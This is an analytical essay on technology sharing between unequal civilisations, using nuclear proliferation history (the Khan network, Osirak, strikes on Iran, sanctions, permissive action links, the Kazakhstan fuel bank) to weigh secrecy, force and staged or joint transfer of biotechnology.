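A civilisation that is refused a technology may invent it independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but American academics had reinvented and published it by 1977.

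A technology is easier to invent once people know it is possible. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published sources. Within three years two of them had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible. They still lacked the plutonium to build it, but biotechnology needs no material that scarce, and a government that asks for biotechnology already knows it works.

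Stealing a technology is usually faster than developing it independently. Klaus Fuchs, a physist on the wartime American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and historians commonly think that spying brought the first Soviet test forward by a year or two. Technology can also be taken without documents. Britain once forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for America having memorised how the best spinning machinery worked, and he was soon running a cotton mill in Rhode Island.

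A second supplier may also provide what the first one refuses, as France did for Israel. If each year the recipient has a 3% chance of inventing the technology, a 4% chance of stealing it and a 5% chance of finding another supplier, its chance of getting it by at least one of these routes is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 11.5% a year. The secret would then last nearly nine years on average. Preventing all theft would extend that to only about thirteen years.

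### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole nuclear technology and later supplied it to others. From 1972 he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. His job included translating documents about the latest designs. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975, a year and a half after India's nuclear explosion, with copies of designs and a list of the firms that made the parts.

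Pakistan could not make many of the parts for its centrifuges, so it bought them. European governments watched exports of complete centrifuges much more closely than those of steel tubes, vacuum pumps and valves, and many firms were happy to sell. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. By then his laboratory at Kahuta was enriching uranium.

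Khan and his associates later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. They supplied Iran with centrifuge designs and parts from 1987, and afterwards dealt with North Korea and Libya. Libya also got drawings for a bomb. The network had middlemen in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia and engineers from several countries, so no government could shut it down just by controlling its own exports. American and British spies eventually got inside it. In October 2003 officials diverted a ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

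Libya paid A. Q. Khan's network tens of millions of dollars, but it had few people who could assemble and run centrifuges and never had a working enrichment plant. Iran had far more engineers and built a large industry from Khan's designs. Withholding know-how can therefore still protect people after the blueprints have leaked, but only until the recipient has trained enough engineers. A leak can also spread quickly, as the first sales to Iran came only about twelve years after Khan returned to Pakistan.

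### The unilateralist's curse

A secret can also get out because one of its holders believes that sharing it is right. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

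Suppose several scientists all want to do good, and any of them can publish a discovery alone. Each estimates how good or bad publication would be, with some error. The decision then depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate, even if the average estimate is that publication would be a disaster. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

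Suppose five civilisations hold a technology that none of them should share, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to share it. The chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 civilisations, it would be about 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each holder gives weight to the others' views and becomes less ready to act alone. For example, the holders could vote. Suppose each of the five also has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a transfer that should go ahead.

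| Rule for the five holders | Chance they share when they should not | Chance they fail to share when they should |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may share | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote works very well here, but only because the holders make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same mistaken report, voting would help much less. They would also have to know about each other and obey the result, which would be hard for rival governments. The calculation also assumes good intentions. Khan's network had financial motives as well, so holders like that are more dangerous than the curse alone would make them.

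The table also shows a drawback of conformity. If any of the five may share a cure, the sick will almost certainly get it, but if all must agree, one mistaken holder can stop it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair point about ordinary innovations, but it is weaker where one mistake could kill millions, because such a mistake could outweigh a great many good decisions.

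### When do sanctions work?

A country that withholds technology can also threaten to punish anyone who tries to get it elsewhere. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that a government that fears sanctions enough never starts a nuclear programme. Sanctions therefore look like a failure, because they fall mainly on governments that have already decided to put up with them and have usually carried on.

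Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four go ahead, and sanctions don't stop them. Anyone who studied only those four would conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat had prevented four-fifths of the programmes.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University says that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. He dates the change to the late 1970s, when the United States Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that sanctions caused the decline. Better evidence is that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. Scholars who discussed Miller's later book for the ISSF forum found his case for the influence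 of American sanctions convincing.

Threats work better if the other side believes that obeying will end the punishment. Miller (2019) recommends lifting sanctions promptly once a country makes a deal, and not withholding relief over unrelated disputes. This is hard for a democracy to promise. Another contributor to the ISSF discussion notes that President Trump overturned his predecessor's nuclear agreement with Iran.

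The evidence on sanctions counts against refusing to share anything. Sanctions deter a country that would lose something it already gets from the other side, such as trade or protection. An advanced civilisation that has never provided anything has little to withdraw, so it has few ways short of force to influence what the less advanced one does next.

### Who bombs nuclear programmes?

Sanctions rarely stop a programme that is already running, so some governments have tried bombing. Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that a fair comparison of such methods has to consider both their chances of success and the dangerous reactions they may provoke.

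The strikes Fuhrmann surveyed date back to the Second World War, when the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied German scientists with heavy water.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two states had fought violently before, if the other state was very autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, but they did not test whether other methods would give the same result.

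If this is right, a recipient could not protect its laboratories just by threatening to retaliate. A threat might even make an attack more likely, because governments seem to strike when they are most afraid of what the other side would do with a bomb.

The study explains why governments attack but not whether attacking works. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, concludes that carefully aimed strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by trying harder. Strikes can also drive a programme underground and leave the attacker feeling safer than it is.

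### Did the Osirak strike slow Iraq down?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and that was not yet running. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

Drawing on Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

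Other sceptics add that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had misused it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at the site, according to *Operation Opera Redux*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy.

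Both sides can be partly right, because a strike may reduce a country's ability to build a bomb while making it want one more. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would take it five years, and a strike raises those figures to 80% and ten years. After seven years, the strike will have cut the chance that the country has a bomb from 20% to zero, but after twelve it will have raised that chance from 20% to 80%.

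The Osirak raid probably increased the long-term danger, but it is only one case. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Civil war broke out in Syria four years later, and the jihadist group Islamic State then captured much of the province where the reactor had stood, so many people are glad it was gone. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, discusses both raids and warns that a strike can bring international sanctions or a full war. It adds that a milder solution may turn up if a government waits, as happened with Libya.

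### What have the strikes on Iran achieved?

Iran's enrichment industry, which grew out of its purchases from Khan's network, has faced much larger attacks. Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that had not formally ended by November.

Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten basic bombs after a little more enrichment.

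American officials have given conflicting accounts of the damage. On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in writing that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that the country had made no effort to rebuild it (Hall and Schneid, 2026). Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) noted that her spoken testimony contradicted this. The next day she told the House Intelligence Committee that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage before the new war and still intended to rebuild its enrichment capability (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

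The 2025 strikes appear to have added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that before the strikes American intelligence estimated this time at three to six months, and after them at about nine to twelve. The second war had not changed the estimate by May 2026.

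In October Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no repair work since June 2025 at any of Iran's damaged nuclear facilities (The Straits Times, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites*, 2026). But the agency has had to rely mostly on remote monitoring, and Iran may be building elsewhere. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground Iranian nuclear site, in 2026 than at any earlier time. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026) describes another large site inside a mountain, whose purpose outside analysts have not been able to establish.

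Nobody outside Iran seems to know where the enriched uranium is. In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the Arms Control Association considers it likely that the uranium enriched to 60% survived the 2025 strikes. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency withdrew them during the attacks for their safety, and Iran has kept them out of most sites since. In November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, again reported that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material.

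In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blames the attackers, saying that Iran won't accept being bombed while others demand detailed information about its sites. His argument is self-serving, because the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel first attacked. He still has a point, since a list of what is stored where would help anyone planning another raid. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026).

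The bombing does not seem to have made Iran more willing to compromise either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an American intelligence assessment from July that continued strikes would probably have little effect on Iran's demands. The attacks also put bystanders at risk. The IAEA found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

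It is too early to say whether the strikes on Iran made an Iranian bomb less likely. They destroyed much equipment, and there is no sign that Iran has built a weapon. But they have left the IAEA unable to account for uranium that its inspectors used to check regularly.

Force would probably be less effective against biotechnology. Pilots can find an enrichment plant, but a laboratory that makes new diseases could fit in the basement of a hospital, and bombing it might release what was inside. A giver centuries ahead might have good enough surveillance to find every such laboratory, but it would have to watch the recipient's people constantly, which would be much closer to ruling them than to defending itself.

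### Mill on intervention

Even a strike that works may be wrong. In his 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that outsiders should not usually fight to free a people from its own government. He thought that people who get their liberty from foreign soldiers will probably lose it again, because they have not learned how to keep it by winning it themselves. He allowed intervention where another foreign power was already helping to hold the people down, because outside help then only restores the balance.

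This resembles the argument that a society should have only the technology it can invent, and it has a similar weakness. People who love liberty as much as anyone may still fail to overthrow a tyrant because he has more cannons.

Mill did not extend his rule to peoples he called barbarous. He thought they would not keep such rules in return and would probably benefit from being conquered. "Barbarians have no rights as a *nation*", he wrote, except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one. He was defending British rule in India, among other conquests, and he had worked for the East India Company for 35 years.

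Hardly anybody now accepts this exclusion. Indian states had courts, treaties and ambassadors, so Mill was wrong about the facts. He also let the conqueror decide who was barbarous and when they had learned enough to govern themselves, although the conqueror profited from continuing to rule them. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

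An advanced civilisation could easily repeat Mill's mistake, because any society far enough behind can look barbarous. A giver might still be justified in using force against a weaker society, but its reasons would also have to apply to an equal.

### Pre-emption and prevention

Lawyers call an attack pre-emptive if it is meant to stop another attack that is about to happen. In the 1840s the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, protesting about a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that might arise later, and is often launched because of the commitment problem.

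The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this covers force against an imminent attack, but far fewer think it covers force to prevent a more distant threat, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. Roll Call reported that Gabbard declined to say at the Senate hearing in March 2026 whether Iran had been an imminent nuclear threat. Bombing the recipient's first serious laboratories would be preventive, since nobody there would have made a weapon yet and perhaps nobody ever would.

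The main argument for preventive attack is that a country that waits until a threat is imminent may wait too long. An army gathering at a border gives some warning, but a new disease might not. But almost any country might become dangerous one day, so a rule that allowed attacks on possible future threats would allow far too many wars. It would also let the recipient attack the giver, since the giver is already much more dangerous.

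Counting lives doesn't settle whether a strike is justified, because the result depends on chances that a government could hardly claim to know to within a few percentage points. Suppose that the recipient, if left alone, has a 5% chance of releasing a disease that kills 2 million people, and that a strike would kill 20,000 and lower the chance to 2%. The strike would prevent 60,000 expected deaths from disease, a net saving of 40,000 lives. But if it also had a 3% chance of starting a war that kills 2 million, it would cause 20,000 more expected deaths than it prevents.

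### Russell's threat

Between 1945 and 1948, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in articles and speeches that the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He expected them to give way. In a private letter of 1948, he accepted that a war would devastate Western Europe but still thought it would be worth fighting.

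Russell later denied having said such things, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it. He said he had expected the Russians to yield, and added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". By then he was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament.

His reasoning was not foolish, because if a war was coming anyway, it would kill far fewer people before the Soviet Union had a bomb than after. The Soviet Union did get its bomb, and the nuclear war he feared has not happened. This may have been luck, so it doesn't prove his estimate of the danger was unreasonable. But his example shows how an intelligent and humane person can talk himself into accepting millions of certain deaths to avoid a war that might never come.

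### Who could be trusted to meddle?

Some science fiction sets aside the practical difficulties of intervention to explore whether it would then be right. The Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels is rich, peaceful and in no danger from the societies it manipulates. Its agents secretly plot coups and support one side in other people's wars. The Culture justifies this by the results. The superhuman AIs that plan the interventions calculate from records of many earlier ones that meddling leaves people better off on average.

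Banks shows people suffering both when the Culture intervenes and when it doesn't. In *Look to Windward* (2000), it tries to end a cruel caste system and sets off a civil war that kills billions of people. In *The State of the Art*, a Culture ship visits Earth in the 1970s and decides not to make contact, so that Earth can serve as a control for comparison with the planets where the Culture does intervene. The Culture needs a control to support its case for intervening, because without one it couldn't tell whether a society improved because of the meddling or would have improved anyway. But using Earth as a control also means leaving billions of people to suffer without asking them.

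Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Hard to Be a God* (1964) is more pessimistic. Rumata, an observer from a peaceful future Earth, lives disguised as a nobleman in a brutal medieval kingdom on another planet. He asks a local doctor what he would request from a god. The doctor suggests plenty of food for everybody, and Rumata answers that the strong would take it from the weak. He says that new strong men would replace any the god punished, and that changing human nature would mean replacing the people instead of helping them. The doctor finally asks the god to let people go their own way, but Rumata says he pities them too much to do that.

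Rumata is too quick to dismiss food and medicine, since a vaccine helps a child even under a bad king. But he is right that a gift alone may not change who has power. After soldiers kill the woman he loves, he disobeys his orders and cuts his way through the city with his swords. A ban on interfering that depends on the observers' self-control may fail when they see enough suffering.

Humans are the weaker party in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story by the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A human ship meets aliens who eat most of their own children and consider this the foundation of morality. The children can think and suffer, and the crew want to stop the practice by force. Then a far more advanced species arrives. It has abolished pain, and it is as horrified that humans let their children suffer as the crew are by the child-eaters. It intends to change humanity too.

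In one ending the humans give in. In the other they blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the human worlds, killing everybody who cannot get away in time. The story is a good test of any argument for intervention. If superior strength and sincere moral horror are enough to justify changing the child-eaters, they also justify changing us. Most readers who want to rescue the alien children will look for a further reason, perhaps that those children are begging to live while human children are not asking for pain to be abolished. That reason puts the wishes of those who suffer above the feelings of the society that wants to intervene.

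### What evidence could justify the intervener?

An intervener usually decides for itself whether the danger justifies force, so the unilateralist's curse applies to force as well as to sharing. If each of five powers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must bomb the recipient, there is again a 41% chance that at least one of them attacks.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly using force to keep a technology from others can go. The United States and Britain said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had searched the country for almost four months without finding any, and they wanted more time. The invaders went in anyway and found no stockpiles of the kind they had described. They had relied mainly on their own intelligence agencies and discounted the inspectors, who were the only independent people able to check.

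A government that wants to be believed should therefore show its evidence to people who have nothing to gain from the war, and accept that they may say no. It should also state in advance what it expects the attack to achieve and what would count as failure. Later evidence could contradict "Iran will need at least five more years to build a bomb", for example, but almost any result would fit "we will set the programme back". The government should first have tried milder measures, such as inspections or an offer of vaccines in return for closing the laboratories. And it should be willing to have its own laboratories held to the same rule by a stronger power.

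These conditions would rule out most preventive attacks, though perhaps not all. If the giver saw a government preparing to release a plague next week, it might have no time to consult anybody, but attacking then would be pre-emption rather than prevention. A danger a few years away is a harder case, because there is time to consult but no impartial body with enough information and authority to decide. The closest thing on Earth is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

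A civilisation that intervenes by force could at least agree to pay for its mistakes. In 1981 the UN Security Council declared that Iraq was entitled to redress for Israel's destruction of the Osirak nuclear reactor, but Israel never paid any.

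## Are there safer ways to share than handing everything over?

A giver that cannot keep biotechnology secret for long, and has no good reason to attack anyone, can still share part of it. It can supply products but keep the know-how, send protective technology first, build in locks, transfer the technology in stages, or own the laboratories jointly with the recipient. These arrangements address different dangers, so a giver would probably combine several.

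### Products without know-how

A giver can supply medicines and keep the laboratories at home, or sell electricity instead of a reactor. Under a 2010 agreement, Russia's state nuclear company builds, owns and runs the Akkuyu power station in Turkey and sells the electricity there. AI companies similarly let people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy.

In the biotechnology case, this removes most of the danger of misuse, because nobody in the recipient society learns to alter germs. The main drawback is that the recipient comes to depend on the giver. Suppose the giver supplies vaccines for 2 million newborns a year, and the recipient would need five years to find another source. If a quarrel stopped the shipments, 10 million children would go unprotected. A two-year reserve would reduce that to 6 million and give the two governments two years to settle the quarrel before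 any child missed a vaccine.

A reserve reassures the recipient only if the giver can't block access to it. But if the recipient's government controls it, a ruler can deny vaccines to a rebellious province. An independent body could hold the reserve instead. The World Health Organization, UNICEF and two humanitarian groups already manage emergency stocks of several vaccines this way. In early 2024 their cholera stock ran out because there were many outbreaks and only one company supplied the vaccine. A reserve can cover an interruption in supply, but it can't make up for a lack of factories.

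### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The most developed reserve of this kind is a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA owns and controls at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The uranium is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. Donors gave $150 million to set up and run the bank, according to NS Energy, and the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019. Supporters hoped that a country sure of its fuel supply would be less likely to build its own enrichment plant, as Fox News' *Uranium reserve that could discourage weapons proliferation to be established in Kazakhstan* explains.

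A country can ask for uranium if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a power station and it cannot buy any elsewhere. It must be in good standing with the inspectors and pay the market price. The IAEA's board of 35 governments approved these criteria, and the agency's director general decides whether a request meets them. A supplier that has quarrelled with a customer therefore can't block the sale by itself.

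Nobody had used the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan when the plant's operator was asked about it, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still have reassured some governments, but there is no clear sign that it has led any country to drop plans for enrichment. It is also small. Kazinform's *IAEA on Low Enriched Uranium Bank creation in Kazakhstan* says it could run one large reactor, enough to power a big city, for three years. A country with ten such reactors would use it up in less than four months. Before the uranium can be used, a factory has to turn it into fuel rods, and because Kazakhstan is landlocked, every shipment needs a neighbour's permission to pass.

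Suppliers and customers tend to see dependence differently. New Paradigms Forum, the website of a former American official, accuses China of using nuclear exports to entangle its partners in debt and dependency. The United States used the same kind of dependence to help stop Taiwan's weapons programme. A giver that can cut off supplies can punish misuse, but it can also bully. A two-year reserve of supplies seems a reasonable compromise, because it protects the recipient from a sudden threat but still lets the giver end the relationship.

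### Why a blueprint is not enough

Keeping know-how back can work because people usually can't build the laboratory from a stolen blueprint alone. Much of what skilled people know is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. For example, people learn to ride a bicycle by practising, and reading about it hardly helps.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons. It draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compares the histories of several countries' programmes. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most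 of their hardest problems were in practical engineering.

Countries that tried to copy the American bomb had similar trouble. The Soviet team had a detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader said they still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build its bomb, longer than the Americans had taken, and ended up changing the design. The explosive blocks shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design but still needed several years to master it.

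Even with all the relevant documents, colleagues in the same country can struggle to reproduce each other's success. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how the Livermore laboratory's first two nuclear tests failed, although it had all of Los Alamos's documents. One of the tests left the tower that held the device standing. The tests failed partly because the designers were trying new ideas.

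This evidence doesn't show how long a lack of tacit knowledge delays a bomb, because most of these countries also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain's project had fewer resources than the American one. The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), lists reasons for caution: later teams know that the task is possible, they can learn related skills in civilian industry, and a crude bomb might need less skill than the ones governments have built. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" that cannot stop a determined country.

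The need for tacit knowledge slows help as well as misuse. A giver that wants the recipient to make its own vaccines has to send teachers for years, because a manual can't convey all the skills involved.

The barrier may also be lower in biology than for bombs. Dennis describes a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but that any trained laboratory worker can now carry out with a machine. A civilisation centuries ahead would probably have automated much more skilled work, so exporting its best equipment could be more dangerous than exporting its textbooks.

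### Protective technology first

The giver can also choose what to send first. In China's Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, followers of the philosopher Mozi tried to discourage war by teaching threatened cities how to withstand a siege. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to use one technology to reduce the harm from another.

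The modern version of the idea comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He argued that a ban on a profitable technology probably won't stop everyone from developing it, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others, and called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective clothing and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

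Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of helpful technology:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous genes.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is but reduce the harm it does, as a vaccine or an outbreak sensor would.
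- Substitute technologies give the same benefit with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and a vaccine that cannot spread would be a safer substitute.

The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began making long sea voyages, which might have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. An advanced civilisation can choose the order in which it shares its technologies, so that protective ones arrive before the ones that create the danger.

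In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. He notes that a country that felt safe behind a missile shield might be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance and superintelligent AI. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective.

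Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, and he recommends that independent people with different views keep re-evaluating each technology. Sandberg adds that effects are easier to foresee when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. By that standard, a giver can be fairly confident about the effects of finished vaccines and diagnostic tests. It should be less confident about those of a laboratory for developing vaccines, where protective and dangerous work use the same skills. To keep a vaccine from helping an attacker, the giver could offer it to the recipient's neighbours at the same time.

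### Should a giver supply locks for other people's bombs?

If the recipient already has a dangerous technology, the giver can offer devices that make it safer. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from exploding until someone enters a code that senior commanders control. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries where soldiers might have seized them. In 1962 an American official described the idea publicly, hoping the Soviet Union would copy it.

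People who have a lock may not use it properly. Sandberg reports that many American officers resented the locks, that installation took years, and that the military may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that militants or a disloyal officer might get hold of one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They considered offering Pakistan coded locks, but decided against it. Government lawyers thought sharing the locks might break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a country like Pakistan to acquire nuclear weapons. The locks might also have revealed secrets about American bombs, and Pakistani officers suspected the Americans would hide a switch in them that could disable the weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million on training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, and Pakistan says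 it has developed its own locks.

Supporters of sharing the locks argued that a stolen bomb could kill people in any country, no matter how its owner had acquired it. Opponents replied that a safer arsenal might also be easier to use. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which made theft and hasty use harder. With reliable locks, it might have felt safe enough to keep assembled weapons ready near the border.

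Suppose a country keeps five weapons ready to fire, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of unauthorised use. The total risk is about 0.05% a year. If locks reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000 per weapon, but the country then keeps 50 weapons ready, the total risk doubles to about 0.1%.

The case for sharing locks is much stronger if the country will keep its weapons ready anyway. Pakistan tested a short-range missile for battlefield use in 2011, and such a weapon is most useful near the front. Guards and alarms for storage sites seem safer to offer first, because they make leaving the weapons in storage more attractive.

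Rivals sometimes share safety measures, but these arrangements are fragile. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to civilian nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn from the United States. In 2016 the two governments opened a centre near Beijing for work on protecting nuclear material. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

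Biotechnology has a partial equivalent of the coded lock. The giver could supply machines that make DNA but stop when somebody enters a sequence from a known dangerous germ. Sandberg thinks such screening has to go beyond lists of known germs, because a new germ would not be on them. Screening also would not stop someone from stealing a live sample.

### Sharing in stages

A giver can share its technology in stages, checking the results of each before deciding whether to continue. This limits the damage from an early mistake and gives the recipient time to train inspectors. But somebody has to decide when the recipient is ready for the next stage, and the giver may be tempted to keep changing the requirements.

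North Macedonia's attempt to join the European Union shows how this can happen. The country became an official candidate in 2005, but Greece objected to its name, then Macedonia. North Macedonia took its current name in 2019. France then blocked the start of membership talks because it wanted to reform how the EU admits new members, and Bulgaria later blocked them over history and language. Each government may have had sincere reasons, but a country that sees this happen has less reason to make the next sacrifice.

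A giver could make such changes harder by publishing the tests before the first stage and letting assessors from several societies judge the results. It could also leave the equipment for the next stage with a third party, who would release it when the recipient passed. Kazakhstan's fuel bank is the closest real example, since its uranium already belongs to the IAEA and no supplier can take it back. The giver would still want some way to stop in an emergency, so it might be allowed, for example, one six-month suspension, after which the assessors would decide whether sharing should resume.

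The tests also have to measure the right thing. If an accident delays the next stage, laboratories will hide their accidents. Even several years without an accident are weak evidence that the recipient is careful. Suppose a careful recipient has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, a careless one has a 10% chance, and the recipient is equally likely to be either. Five years without an accident would raise the probability that it is careful only from 50% to about 62%.

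Unannounced drills can reveal more. The assessors might send hospitals harmless samples that resemble a new disease and see how quickly anyone raises the alarm. If a careful society passes such a drill 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, passing two independent drills would raise the probability that a society is careful from 50% to 90%.

Staged transfers can also break down when the giver loses patience. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb but never delivered it. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks" who read but did not speak, according to MacKenzie. When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the designers shredded their papers on how to set off a bomb, but the Chinese managed to read them. China tested its own bomb four years later. A giver should therefore make each stage useful by itself and avoid stopping when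 the recipient has nearly everything it needs to finish alone.

### Owning the technology together

The giver and the recipient could put the dangerous equipment under a shared institution, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy. Both would share the benefits, and neither could use the equipment alone. This would make it harder for the giver to cut the recipient off, and for the recipient to misuse a laboratory where half the staff were foreigners.

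Joint ownership has worked well for some technologies. From 1964 a group of countries owned Intelsat, a network of communications satellites. Most of them got telephone and television links without learning how to build a satellite. The American member had more than 60% of the votes at first, but later agreements limited any member to 40%. A giver that pays for nearly everything will probably insist on control at the start, so the members should set out in the founding agreement when that control will end.

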